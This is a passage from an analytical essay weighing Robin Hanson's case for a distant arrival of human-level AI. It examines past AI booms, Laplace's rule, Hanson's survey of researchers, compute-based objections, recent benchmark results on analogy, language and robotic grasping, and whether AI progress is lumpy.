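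Uneven spacing between the booms doesn't weaken the claim that the forecasts keep failing. A more serious problem is that the oldest cases involve a different kind of machine. By Hanson's account, computers only became important in the 1950s. People in the 1930s were worried about factory machinery, and no improvement to a loom or an assembly line would have produced a machine that could draft a contract. They were also living through a depression that had put millions out of work for other reasons.

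Grouping 1930s machinery with 1980s software makes sense when asking whether people misjudge the distance between an impressive machine and one that can do everything a person does. Human judgment hasn't changed much since 1930, and Hanson's claim that our own minds feel deceptively simple to us would apply to any machine. The failures of the 1930s are therefore a good reason to distrust people who are impressed by demonstrations. But a given attempt's chance of success depends on the machine, so those failures are almost no evidence of what a language model will be able to do in 2035.

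Hanson's premises fit some AI booms better than others, and they fit the 1960s best. The 1954 translation display and Winograd's program that conversed about blocks were the kind of demonstration Hanson describes, and Simon's forecasts were as bold as the argument requires. Hanson adds that people at the time thought a program able to master chess could surely do anything.

The 1980s boom fits the pattern less neatly. DEC's XCON was a working product, so customers had more than demonstrations to go on. Feigenbaum promised programs that would match specialists, a much smaller claim than that machines would replace everyone, and McDermott and Schank were already worrying publicly about a collapse. The press did carry excited forecasts, which Hanson believed, but experts agreed less than a list of failed predictions implies.

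No earlier boom ended with machines replacing human workers in general, but many narrower hopes, such as dictation software, came true late. If earlier enthusiasts were often right about what machines would do but wrong about when, their record supports adding years to today's forecasts. It is hard to say how many, since "several decades" would fit the record about as well as "more than a century".

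### A boom past its peak

Hanson also used his history of past booms to judge the present one. In an interview that the Future of Life Institute released on 24 November 2022, he said that we were near the tail end of the 2010s boom, "or after the peak at least". OpenAI released ChatGPT six days later, and the boom grew far larger.

This forecast was badly wrong, but Hanson had some grounds for it. Technology shares had fallen heavily during 2022, and he observed that their rise over the previous decade had been less dramatic than in the dot-com years. The error doesn't refute his main argument, since a boom can peak later than expected and still end without human-level AI. But it weakens the case for forecasting AI without following its technical details, because someone studying language models closely in the autumn of 2022 had a better chance of seeing what was coming than someone counting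 thirty-year intervals.

The historian Rutger Bregman compares forecasters' track records instead of past booms, and his comparison favours the optimists about AI's abilities. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) describes one group of experts who dismissed AI as hype and were wrong for over a decade, and another whose predictions sounded insane but were right. He thinks events are now running five months ahead of the second group's scariest predictions.

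The sceptics he criticises are easier to refute than Hanson. The analyst Ed Zitron, for example, kept predicting that AI would stop improving, whereas Hanson expected it to go on improving for a very long time. The successful predictions also concerned the next few years of progress, and AI has yet to replace nearly all human work. Still, some of today's forecasters have made a run of successful AI predictions, which Simon had not done when he made his forecast in 1965. That is a real difference between this boom and the earlier ones.

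In his remarks about passionate minorities, Hanson says that, as a general rule, contrarians are usually wrong. In 2022 this rule counted against people who expected human-level AI soon. Industry estimates now fall within a few decades, so Hanson is the contrarian, at least among people who follow the subject closely.

### What can five failures show?

Hanson's "one in five" is a rough figure, and a standard formula, Laplace's rule, gives something close to it. The rule applies to repeated attempts that all have the same unknown chance of success. It starts by treating every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusts for the results so far. If *s* of *n* attempts have succeeded, the next one's chance of success is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five failures and no successes give (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 14%.

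The formula comes from a weighted average of all possible values of *p*, the true chance of success. Each value is weighted by the probability of five failures in a row, (1 − *p*)⁵, so low values count more. The average is (1/42) ÷ (1/6), or 1/7.

The same rule can produce a date if booms keep arriving every thirty years. After five failures, the chance that the next attempt fails is 6/7. If it fails, the chance that the following one fails is 7/8, then 8/9, and so on. The first six of these fractions multiply to exactly one half, so success is as likely as not by the sixth boom, counting the present one. The table shows how much the result depends on which past cases are counted.

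| Past failures counted | Chance that this boom succeeds | Chance that this boom or the next succeeds | Even odds reached in the |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s and 1980s | 25% | 40% | 2070s |
| Also the 1930s | 20% | 33% | 2100s |
| Also the 1910s | 17% | 29% | 2130s |
| Also the 1820s | 14% | 25% | 2160s |

The bottom rows give dates surprisingly close to 2150, though Hanson did not reach that date this way. Each extra failure moves the date back thirty years, so counting only the two booms in AI itself gives a date in the 2070s. No row justifies being "pretty sure" that human-level AI is more than thirty years away, because a boom in the 2040s would fall within that period, and even the longest list gives a one-in-four chance that either the present boom or that one succeeds.

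A more serious problem is the assumption that each boom is an independent try with the same chance of success. For example, a crew might dig a 301-metre tunnel at a metre a day, with somebody announcing every evening that they will break through tomorrow. After 300 days the announcement has been wrong 300 times, and Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 302 chance of a breakthrough the next day, when a breakthrough is in fact certain. The crew's record is a good reason to ignore the announcements, but only measuring the tunnel can show how much rock is left.

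AI could be like the tunnel. Whether human-level AI arrives in 2035 or 2150, every attempt to build it in the 1960s and 1980s would have failed, so those failures are not evidence for one date over the other. They are evidence against the idea that human-level AI was easy, or that a striking demonstration means it is close. Hanson was right to learn those lessons, but they don't show when human-level AI will arrive.

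Hanson mostly thinks of AI as a distance to be covered. He told AI Impacts that if a field has taken many decades to get halfway, it is very unlikely to finish in the next five years, and much less likely than a constant yearly chance would suggest. Unlike counting booms, that reasoning could support his confidence about the next thirty years. But it needs a measurement of how far the field has come, and Hanson relies on people who have worked in AI for a long time to provide it. In 2019 he said he would be very surprised to find any researcher with broad experience who thought human-level AI was almost here.

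## Does slow past progress in AI's subfields imply a century or more?

In August 2012, Hanson attended a conference on uncertainty in AI and began asking experienced researchers how far AI had come. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) guessed that over the previous twenty years the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeably speeding up. He was surest of this for work that uses probability, which he knew best. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. If the rest of AI was similar, he reasoned, human-level AI was at least a century away, "and maybe a great many centuries, at current rates of progress".

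Video In Sentences Out, the program that most impressed Hanson at the conference, gives an idea of what AI could do then. It wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges checked 2,247 pairings of a video and a sentence. They found that the sentence was true in 26.7% of cases and described something important in the video in only 7.9%. Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive" for such a hard problem.

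### The survey and its arithmetic

Hanson kept asking researchers he met at conferences and private events the same question until 2017. We can call the result a fractional-progress estimate, because it extrapolates from the share of the way to human level that a field has come in a given time. Hanson wanted people to judge their field as they had conceived of it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they might define it by whatever had worked since, which would make progress look faster than it was.

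AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists about fifteen answers. These five show the range:

| Subfield | Researcher and year | Progress in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | None |
| Natural language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
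| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |

Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that obeys a set of rules, as in making a school timetable with no clashes. Knowledge representation means storing facts in a form a program can reason with.

The last column is the total time a field needs at its past rate, minus the 20 years already passed. A field that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years needs 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years in total, which leaves 380. At 10%, the total is 200 years, with 180 left, and at 20% it is 100 years, with 80 left. Hanson's "two to four centuries" corresponds to answers of 5 to 10%.

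The median of the fifteen answers was 5%. Mitchell gave that answer in 2012, which would put human-level analogical reasoning in 2392. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) gives the same date, 372 years from 2020, as the median for Hanson's whole sample.

AI Impacts converted the answers about subfields into a date for AI as a whole by assuming that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Hanson thought a machine would need human-level ability in most subfields, which pushes the date later. The date would be earlier if language and a few kinds of reasoning were enough. If every subfield had to reach human level, Dollar's answer alone would imply a wait of two thousand years.

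### Why not just ask for a date?

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson accepted that researchers asked for a date usually give one 40 or 50 years away. He distrusts those dates because they change with the wording of the question. In one survey, researchers predicted that it would take about twice as long for most people to lose their jobs to machines as for computers to be able to do almost everything.

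Hanson explains this with construal-level theory, a psychological theory that people think about distant things in simple, abstract terms and neglect messy details, but notice the difficulties in things that are close. Most people feel sure they will have a happy marriage someday, but are less sure how next week will go with the person they are seeing. Similarly, a researcher who has spent twenty years on a hard problem will remember what didn't work when asked how much of it is solved.

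That is a reasonable argument for asking about the past, but the percentages are still imprecise. Faltings and Henry Kautz both said that constraint satisfaction programs had overtaken people twenty years before, while Francesca Rossi, an expert in the closely related field of constraint reasoning, answered 10% and said that progress was slowing. Kautz put language at 10% three years after Cardie had put it at 20%, which changes the remaining wait from 80 years to 180. Timothy Meese, who answered 5%, studies early vision in humans and may have been judging how well scientists understand human eyesight rather than how well machines see.

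Hanson also said the past is a guide only while researchers work on similar problems with similar tools and incentives, and "if the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant". The regime did change later in 2012, when the Toronto network won the ImageNet contest and researchers began to switch to large neural networks.

The switch is visible in Hanson's own data. Everyone who reported a steady pace did so in 2012. The four people who reported acceleration answered between 2014 and 2016, and three of them said when it began. David Kelley said in 2015 that it had come only in the last two or three years, and Kautz and Jeff Legault said in 2016 that it had come in the last five. An average over twenty years obscures such a recent change. Two others, Meese and Rossi, thought their fields were slowing, so the acceleration had not reached every field.

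### A larger survey with a much shorter wait

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a version of Hanson's question. Each respondent estimated what fraction of the distance their field had covered so far between where it stood when they joined and the point where software would match people at the tasks the field studies. AI Impacts could use 107 of the 111 responses, and left out those that put progress at 100% or more. It extrapolated in the same way as for Hanson's sample, but used each respondent's own number of years in the field.

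| Group | Responses | Median wait, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample, 2012–2017 | About 15 | 372 years |
| All respondents, 2016 | 107 | 36 years |
| Under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 years |

Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years' experience, which accounts for part of the gap. A wait of 142 years would end in 2162, close to the median of about 2150 that he later gave. But eight people are very few to base a date on, and they still expected a wait less than half as long as Hanson's sample did.

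Veterans' answers would imply longer waits if most of the progress were recent. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance between 1996 and 2006, and another 15% between 2006 and 2016. Somebody who joined in 1996 has seen 20% in twenty years, and at that pace the rest would take 80 years. Somebody who joined in 2006 has seen 15% in ten years, which implies about 53 more. Both describe the history accurately, but the newcomer's figure is a better guide if the recent pace continues. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their field was accelerating. Newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen, and AI Impacts left both explanations open.

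The 2016 survey poses another problem for Hanson, because it also asked respondents directly when machines would reach human level, and the median answer was 2056, the same year the fractions implied. So asking about past progress does not by itself produce a long forecast. Hanson's sample was made up of different people with a different mix of specialties, since the 2016 respondents included nobody who worked on analogical reasoning or knowledge representation.

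One result does fit his idea about abstract thinking. Researchers who answered for machine learning as a whole implied a wait of 32 years, while those who answered for a narrow subfield implied 44. If machine learning as a whole reaches human level, its subfields presumably have too, so the wait for the whole field should not be shorter. People seem to see more obstacles when they think about their own subfield.

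### A thousand times more computing power

The researchers Mark Xu and Carl Shulman object that all these extrapolations of the "current rate of progress" assume that computing power will also keep growing as it has. The computing power available to AI researchers grew by a factor of about a thousand in the twenty years before Hanson's survey, and 372 years of such growth would produce an absurd amount of it.

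Their calculation assumes that the price of computing keeps falling tenfold about every 7.7 years, as it had been. Over 372 years that is 48 tenfold falls, so a given sum of money would buy 10⁴⁸ times as much computing. If the world economy also grew by 3.5% a year, and spending on AI grew with it, there would be about 10⁵ times as much money to spend. That money would buy about 10⁵³ times as much computing in total.

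GPT-3, the language model Xu and Shulman took as the state of the art, needed roughly 10²³ calculations to train. The extrapolation therefore puts the arrival of human-level AI at the point when a single training run can use 10⁷⁶. That is vastly more than all the computing nervous systems did during the evolution of human intelligence, and more than ordinary computers could have done with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth. Xu and Shulman know that such growth is physically impossible. They argue that a forecast implying such a requirement must be mistaken, because evolution produced human minds with far less computing.

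The 142-year estimate is more plausible by this test. It implies a training run of about 10⁴³ calculations, roughly on the scale of evolution. That still seems high for engineers, who can design things on purpose, but it is not absurd.

Xu and Shulman think the error lies in extrapolating along a straight line when the inputs grow exponentially. They compare it to trying to save $10 billion by putting $1 in an account that grows by 10% a year. The account reaches $1 billion, a tenth of the target, after 217 years, and the other $9 billion arrives in the next 24. Someone who extrapolated along a straight line from the first 217 years would expect the whole process to take about 2,170.

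The multiplication works if you measure progress on a logarithmic scale, which counts each tenfold increase as an equal step. Growing from $1 to $10 billion takes ten such steps. The account completes the first step, reaching $10, after 24 years, so all ten take about 240 years.

The time implied by an answer like "5% in twenty years" depends heavily on the scale used to measure ability. If computing power keeps growing a thousandfold every twenty years and ability rises in proportion to it, the remaining 95% takes less than nine years, because a twentyfold increase is enough. If each thousandfold increase instead adds the same five percentage points, the remaining 95% takes 380 years. Neither figure is a serious forecast, and the researchers who answered "5%" didn't say which scale they had in mind.

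Hanson's other writing suggests the slower reading. He expects exponential gains in hardware to bring a roughly steady rate of automation, as in the earlier example of jobs spread over twenty steps of difficulty. But his forecast would then require something like 10⁵³ times more computing power, so the objection would apply in full. Xu and Shulman instead expect most of the progress people perceive to come near the end. A human brain is less than ten times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet few people would rate a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities as 90% of the way to human level.

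One could reply that the bottleneck is ideas rather than computing power. Perhaps nobody would know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computing power, in which case the missing ideas might take centuries to find, however much computing power grew in the meantime. Cyc, the project to write down common sense by hand, supports this reply, since faster computers would not have made it succeed.

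Hanson cannot easily use this reply, however, because he has suggested that better hardware lets researchers explore better algorithms. The history of neural networks supports this. Backpropagation was well known by 1986, but researchers needed the chips and data of 2012 to win an image contest with it. Even if the reply held, the objection would still apply in another form, because the number of researchers and the amount of data were also growing, and a straight-line forecast assumes that they will keep growing.

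The same reasoning should make people cautious about the short forecasts. Respondents in 2016 had just seen the computing power used for the largest models grow about tenfold a year for a few years, and it cannot keep growing at that rate for 36 years.

### Analogy and language since the survey

Hanson's respondents answered between nine and fourteen years ago, long enough to compare the pace they implied with actual progress. At Mitchell's estimated pace of 5% in twenty years, analogical reasoning would have gone from 5% to 8.5% of the way to human-level ability by 2026. At Cardie's 20%, language would be about a third of the way there.

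Mitchell's field is the easiest to check because it had standard puzzles. She had developed Copycat with Douglas Hofstadter, a program for questions such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *xyz* change to?" Nothing comes after *z*, so an elegant answer is to reverse the idea and move the first letter back, which gives *wyz*.

In 2023 a group led by Taylor Webb reported that GPT-3 did as well as people on several kinds of analogy, including letter puzzles. Mitchell and Martha Lewis doubted this, and rearranged the alphabet so that a model could not rely on sequences common in its training data. People still did well, but the accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-4 fell sharply. In 2024, this was good evidence that the models' ability was shallower than it looked.

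Newer models have overcome that difficulty. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models puzzles in a scrambled alphabet. For example, if the alphabet runs *m, q, a, t, z* and *mqa* changes to *mqt*, then *qat* should change to *qaz*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99% of them. On a harder set, which used letters two places apart, it solved 97%, while people in an earlier study had solved 51.5%. Other models did less well, and GLM-5.3 solved only 29.5% of the harder set. But the best system's score is the right measure here, because the survey was about how far the field had come.

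Progress on visual puzzles has been just as fast. In the ARC-AGI tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second. The third version consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The best result listed for July 2026 was 30%, and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November.

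Part of that jump comes from the software around the model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. Even so, it finished 96% of the levels in fewer moves than the median human player. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 76% on the games with an openly available model running offline on a single graphics card, so a high score doesn't require a giant data centre.

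Some models still do poorly on certain analogies. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new grid puzzles based on concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", each with ten test grids. The best model got 63% of the grids right but solved all ten on fewer than 24% of the puzzles, and it was weakest at counting and at judging whether things were the same or different. However, the paper tested only fairly small, openly available models. A later model of the same family and size as the best one scores 42% on the second ARC-AGI test, less than half of GPT-6.2's score.

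*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested more distant analogies, in which a grid stands for something in the real world. In one puzzle, blocks of ice melt only where they touch hot water. In another, rings slide down a column until they get stuck. Undergraduates solved 69% of the puzzles with one attempt each. GPT-5.2 solved 51%, even though it got credit if any of twelve attempts was right. That is a real gap, but GPT-5.2 is several versions old, and the third ARC-AGI test went from mostly unsolved to solved within a few months.

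Mitchell's estimate therefore failed by a wide margin. Letter puzzles are a fair test of it because Hanson asked people to judge each field as it was twenty years earlier, when those puzzles were at the centre of Mitchell's work. A sceptic could object that puzzles are only a small part of analogical reasoning, which also includes noticing that this year's lawsuit resembles one from 1950. But Hanson's rule, which was meant to stop researchers from exaggerating their progress, also prevents anyone from changing the goal after machines have reached it.

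Language has progressed in much the same way. Researchers in 1993 wanted programs that could translate, take dictation, summarise a document and answer questions about it. The AI researcher Peter Norvig told Hanson in 2014 that translation and speech recognition had become usable, but that "deeper question answering" had far to go. Language models now do all of these things for ordinary customers every day. They also choose easily between "onion" and "bow", the kind of choice that the translation programs of the 1960s got wrong.

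The models' remaining weaknesses appear in longer work. When Epoch gave them some of its own research tasks, Hong found that they tended to rely on their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. These are failures of judgment more than comprehension. Someone who defines language understanding broadly could include them and call the field unfinished, but it is hard to see how anyone could say it has come only a third of the way.

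Video description is harder to score, because a proper comparison would need judges to rate current models' descriptions of the 2012 clips. Models such as Google's Gemini can describe a video at length, and it is very unlikely that nearly three-quarters of their sentences would be false. Hanson had good reason to be impressed by the 2012 program, but its score was a poor guide to how soon a better one would come.

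Some of the other fields have no obvious measure. Wendy Hall put progress in computer-assisted training at less than 1%, and Thore Husfeldt put explanations that people can understand at less than 0.5%. Chatbots now tutor students and explain things at length. But their explanations may not reflect how they reached their answers, and Husfeldt may have meant explanations that do.

### Robotic grasping

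Dollar's estimate has held up best. In 2014 he thought that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way in twenty years, although he had noticed some acceleration. At that pace, it would have gained about half a percentage point since then.

It has certainly gained more than that. Robots are now good at picking up familiar objects. In *Pickalo* (2026), a low-cost system picked copies of one industrial part from a bin at about 600 an hour, with a 97% success rate, though it slowed when only the parts near the edges were left. Having many robots practice at once also helps. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), robots packed a phone successfully in 2 of 120 trials at first, and in 118 of 120 after 96 robots had pooled what they learned from practice. With only four robots, about half the trials succeeded.

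Unfamiliar objects are much harder to grasp. In *Human Universal Grasping* (2026), a robot hand succeeded in two-thirds of its attempts on 30 test objects, some of them awkwardly sized or shaped, compared with 44% and 33% for two earlier methods. That is still far below human level, since a person would rarely fail to pick up a glue stick or an eraser.

*RoboGrade* (2026) collects about 2,300 recordings of robots handling real objects. The robots completed the task in 58% of the recordings, and something harmful happened in a third. Several of the source collections are about robot failures, so the usual success rate may be higher. But harmful events matter even when the robot completes the task, since a kitchen would not keep using a robot that chips plates as it puts them in the rack.

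Progress in language also does not carry over directly to controlling a robot. In *HandsOn* (2026), GPT-6, from the generation of models that beat most people at unfamiliar games, tried to steer a simulated robot hand through everyday tasks. It failed all ten attempts at most tasks, including filling a cup, hammering a nail, opening a laptop and flipping a sponge, but lifted a carton in four of ten. Many attempts ended because the model had used up its allowance of commands, so some of the failures may reflect slowness.

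The hardware is less of an obstacle now. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, notes that a well-known research hand costs more than $100,000, while one with 22 independently driven joints now sells for about $6,500. Cheap hands can form all 33 standard types of human grasp. Pei finds much less evidence that robots can work reliably for long periods, or that a delicate skill learned with one hand carries over to a hand of a different shape.

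Dollar's number was probably too low, but he was right that grasping was much further behind than language. A machine can do nearly all cognitive work without hands. But Hanson prefers a measure that counts jobs, and by that measure clumsy robots could hold AI back long after other fields have caught up.

For cognitive work, the survey no longer supports a wait of a century or more. It implied that by now analogy would have moved less than four percentage points towards human level and language about thirteen, but both have moved most of the way. Running the survey again wouldn't settle how long the remaining gaps will take. If a language researcher now judged that the field had come 80% of the way since 2006, the same calculation would put human level five years away. That estimate would be no more reliable than the earlier one of 380 years, because it would also depend on the remaining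 part being as hard as the part already done.

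## Is what remains many small advances or a few large ones?

If human-level AI needs thousands of modest improvements, it will probably arrive gradually and with plenty of warning. If it needs one or two big ideas, someone could have them next year or in 2200. Hanson calls progress lumpy when it comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. He thinks progress in AI is about as lumpy as in other fields, which is not very lumpy, and this is a large part of why he doubts that human-level AI could surprise us soon.

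### Hanson's case for small steps

Hanson starts with the history of innovation. In his interview with AI Impacts, he described a record of the best locomotive in service at each date since about 1800. Progress wasn't perfectly smooth, but the biggest jumps made up only a small fraction of the total improvement. He thinks most technologies improve this way, partly because a big idea needs many small ones to make it work.

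Hanson finds the same pattern in citations, or how often later papers refer to a given paper. Some fields cite much more than others, but if you divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year, nearly all fields show the same spread. Most papers get few citations, and the most-cited ones account for a fairly small share of the total. Even mathematics, with its reputation for a few powerful theorems, has this spread. In 2018 Hanson proposed using citations to test his own view. If progress in machine learning had come to depend unusually heavily on a few large advances, its citations should be unusually concentrated, and he expected that they were not.

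The high citation rankings of some AI papers don't settle Hanson's test, because a huge field will produce some hugely cited papers even if its citations have the usual spread. The University of Toronto reports that the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, ranks seventh in *Nature*'s list of the century's most-cited papers. But Hinton told *Nature* that AI papers have an advantage because so many other fields draw on them.

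The test also has a weakness that Hanson noticed. Citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field instead of the size of its advance, in which case every field would look equally lumpy, even if some were lumpier than others. He thought this unlikely, but it's easy to see how it could happen. A paper about a new language model may depend entirely on the transformer, yet cite it only once, alongside fifty papers that mattered much less.

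Hanson's remaining argument is about intelligence itself. He says most of the value in what people learn at school or work lies in many specific tools, with relatively little in the most general ones. He thinks minds are also collections of partly specialised tools, several of which work together on any one task. He suspects that people expect a simple secret because they picture intelligence as whatever the mathematician John von Neumann had, and assume that von Neumann was better in about five deep ways rather than 100,000 small ones.

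Brain scans could encourage the same mistake. A program of 100,000 lines may spend 90% of its running time on just 100 of them. In a brain, where everything runs at once, the equivalent of those 100 lines would fill 90% of the volume. A scientist could therefore understand 90% of the brain's tissue and still know very little about how the whole brain works.

### How lumpiness changes the odds

Suppose human-level AI depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, and the average wait is 200 years. The chance of the breakthrough each year is then 1 in 200. The chance of going 30 years without it is 0.995³⁰, or about 86%, so the chance that it comes within 30 years is about 14%.

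Now suppose that it takes four stages, each lasting 50 years on average, and that nobody can start a stage before finishing the one before. The average wait is still 200 years. But 30 years is only enough for 0.6 of a stage on average, and all four have to fit. The chance is:

1 − e^(−0.6) × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6²/2 + 0.6³/6) ≈ 0.003

The terms in the brackets cover the cases in which researchers finish zero, one, two or three stages, which leaves a chance of about 0.3% that they finish all four. So two people who agree on the average wait can differ by a factor of forty on the chance that human-level AI arrives in the next 30 years. This is how Hanson can hold that human-level AI is a couple of centuries off and still dismiss a 1-in-200 chance for next year as too high.

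The low figure assumes that all four stages are still ahead, however. If researchers have already finished some of them, the odds change quickly:

| Stages left | Average wait | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 years | 0.3% |
| 3 | 150 years | 2.3% |
| 2 | 100 years | 12% |
| 1 | 50 years | 45% |

Uncertainty about the pace matters just as much. If you think the average time to complete all four stages is equally likely to be 50 years or 350, your overall average is still 200. But the chance of finishing within 30 years is 22% in the fast case and almost zero in the slow one, so your overall chance is 11%, nearly as high as with a single random breakthrough.

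Expecting many small advances justifies a confident forecast only if you know roughly how many remain and how fast people are making them. Hanson partly agrees, and told AI Impacts that someone with no idea how close we are should treat the arrival date as fairly random. He thinks experienced researchers do know that we aren't close, but the ones he surveyed turned out to be badly wrong about analogy and language.

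Small steps can also produce a sudden result. A comment under Hanson's 2018 post gives the example of the first nuclear bomb, which needed many small improvements. Each one alone added nothing to the largest explosion anyone could make, but together they produced an explosion of 22 kilotons. Office work may show a milder version of this effect. If a task has 50 steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets the whole task right 8% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time. An employer might find the system useless for years and then, after a few modest improvements, want to use it throughout the business.

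### Evidence for large steps

Since 2008 Hanson has argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligence to be a disaster, about whether AI advances in many small steps or a few large ones. In 2017 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using anything people had discovered about the game over the centuries. It became stronger than the program that had beaten the best human players. Its successor AlphaZero did the same in chess, starting with only the rules. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that AI doesn't have to duplicate the work of human civilisation piece by piece.

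Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change your estimate of how large earthquakes usually are, though he allowed that "two big lumps in a row" would be stronger evidence. He also pointed to an analysis that found progress in Go was ahead of the trend when plotted against time, but not when plotted against computing power. Board games also suit this kind of learning unusually well, because a computer can play millions of them, each with a clear result. Nobody can run a café in Stockholm a million times to see which decisions were good.

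Language models are harder to fit into the many-tools view. A transformer splits its input into small pieces, such as fragments of words or square patches of a photograph, and learns which pieces help to predict or interpret the others. The same basic design, trained by backpropagation, is now used for language, computer code, images and mathematics. Developers mostly change the data and the goal. For mathematics and code, for example, they reward the model for answers that a computer verifies as correct. In the 1980s each of these subjects would have needed its own experts and rules. Hanson's blog post *How Lumpy AI Services?* discusses a related forecast by the engineer Eric Drexler, who pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services for different tasks. Such services exist, but many of them now run on a single general model.

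Hanson could answer that a trained network is a collection of partly specialised tools. That may well be true, but the network acquires those tools during training, so researchers do not have to discover them one at a time. Cyc's developers, by contrast, had to write its rules by hand. Even if a mind consists of a vast number of small parts, researchers could still build one if they had a good enough method for learning those parts.

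Hanson told AI Impacts that large gains from better architectures would change his mind. As an AI researcher, he had noticed that papers emphasized a system's architecture, meaning its overall design, while most of the performance seemed to come from the hard work of filling in the details. He said an architecture that improves results by 10% hardly affects when human-level AI arrives, but one that improves them by a factor of 10 or 100 could suddenly put somebody far ahead.

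In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two kinds, transformers and LSTMs (the leading design before 2017), and compared how much computing each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much as the transformer to reach a fairly low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If that trend holds up to the computing budgets of 2023, switching from an LSTM to an early transformer reduces the computing needed by a factor of 352.

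The smaller improvements added much less. Gundlach and colleagues removed later refinements from the transformer one by one and found that most had cut its computing needs by less than half. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from replacing the LSTM, gave a predicted 22-fold improvement on the smallest models, but the actual improvement was about 8-fold. If every doubling of efficiency counts equally, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the progress they could explain up to 2023. Adding a better rule for matching the amount of training text to a model's size raises the share to 88%.

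These figures are extrapolated a long way, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million adjustable weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared 230 published models, credits the transformer with only a 7-fold gain, about a fifth of the improvement in algorithms over nine years, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. This lower estimate is compatible with Hanson's many small steps, although a 7-fold gain is still much closer to his "factor of 10" than to his 10%.

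A single large advance can produce a smooth trend. The transformer's advantage over the other design was modest in small models and grew as companies bought more chips, so a graph of AI ability would show steady progress even if most of it came from one paper. A smooth trend is therefore weak evidence that progress comes from many small advances.

Hanson first argued against lumpiness because he doubted that a single team would leap ahead of the world, and that doubt has held up well. Google published the transformer, its rivals adopted it, and several companies now have models of similar ability. So the ideas behind AI can be lumpy without giving anyone a lasting lead.

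### Do brains or shared culture explain human success?

Human intelligence looks like the result of one very large advance. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, but they use simple tools while humans have traveled to the Moon. If one change in brain design made the difference, one change in AI design might have a similar effect.

Hanson thinks humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees through culture, the ability to accumulate discoveries by copying one another, rather than through a major change in brain architecture. He draws on research into human origins which, as he reads it, finds much the same architecture in the brains of both species. Copying requires close observation, the ability to map another person's movements onto your own, fine control of the hands and a mouth that can make many distinct sounds. Each of these could be a modest improvement on what chimpanzees have. He says a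 human who grew up without any culture would not do much better than a chimpanzee.

In a 2024 debate with Hanson, Shapira argued that brains are more fundamental than culture. He described culture as brains passing notes, and pointed out that each idea still has to make sense inside one brain. Better brains would give apes a better culture, he argued, but more notes wouldn't improve their brains. He also used chess to warn against giving culture too much credit. AlphaZero learned to play well without any books or recorded human games, though in 1970 it would have sounded plausible that people play well only because they have centuries of both to study.

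Hanson's account of human origins doesn't support gradual arrival very well. He says that several modest improvements took our ancestors past a threshold, which allowed humans to take off. An observer watching them improve would have had little warning of the takeoff.

Language models allow a rough test of the dispute, since researchers can change the learner and the culture separately. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on the same kind of text, the transformers learned far more from a given amount of computing. That supports Shapira, because only the "brain" had changed, not the culture. But the amount of text also matters a great deal. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. The resulting models are good for so little data, but comparable to GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Today's models get much of their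 knowledge from training on vastly more text than any human could read.

Some scholars go further and say that culture is nearly all there is to these systems. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) describes language models more as "a new form of information retrieval" than as minds. With the psychologist Alison Gopnik and others, Shalizi compares them to writing and printing, which let people use what others had worked out. Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell developed the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*.

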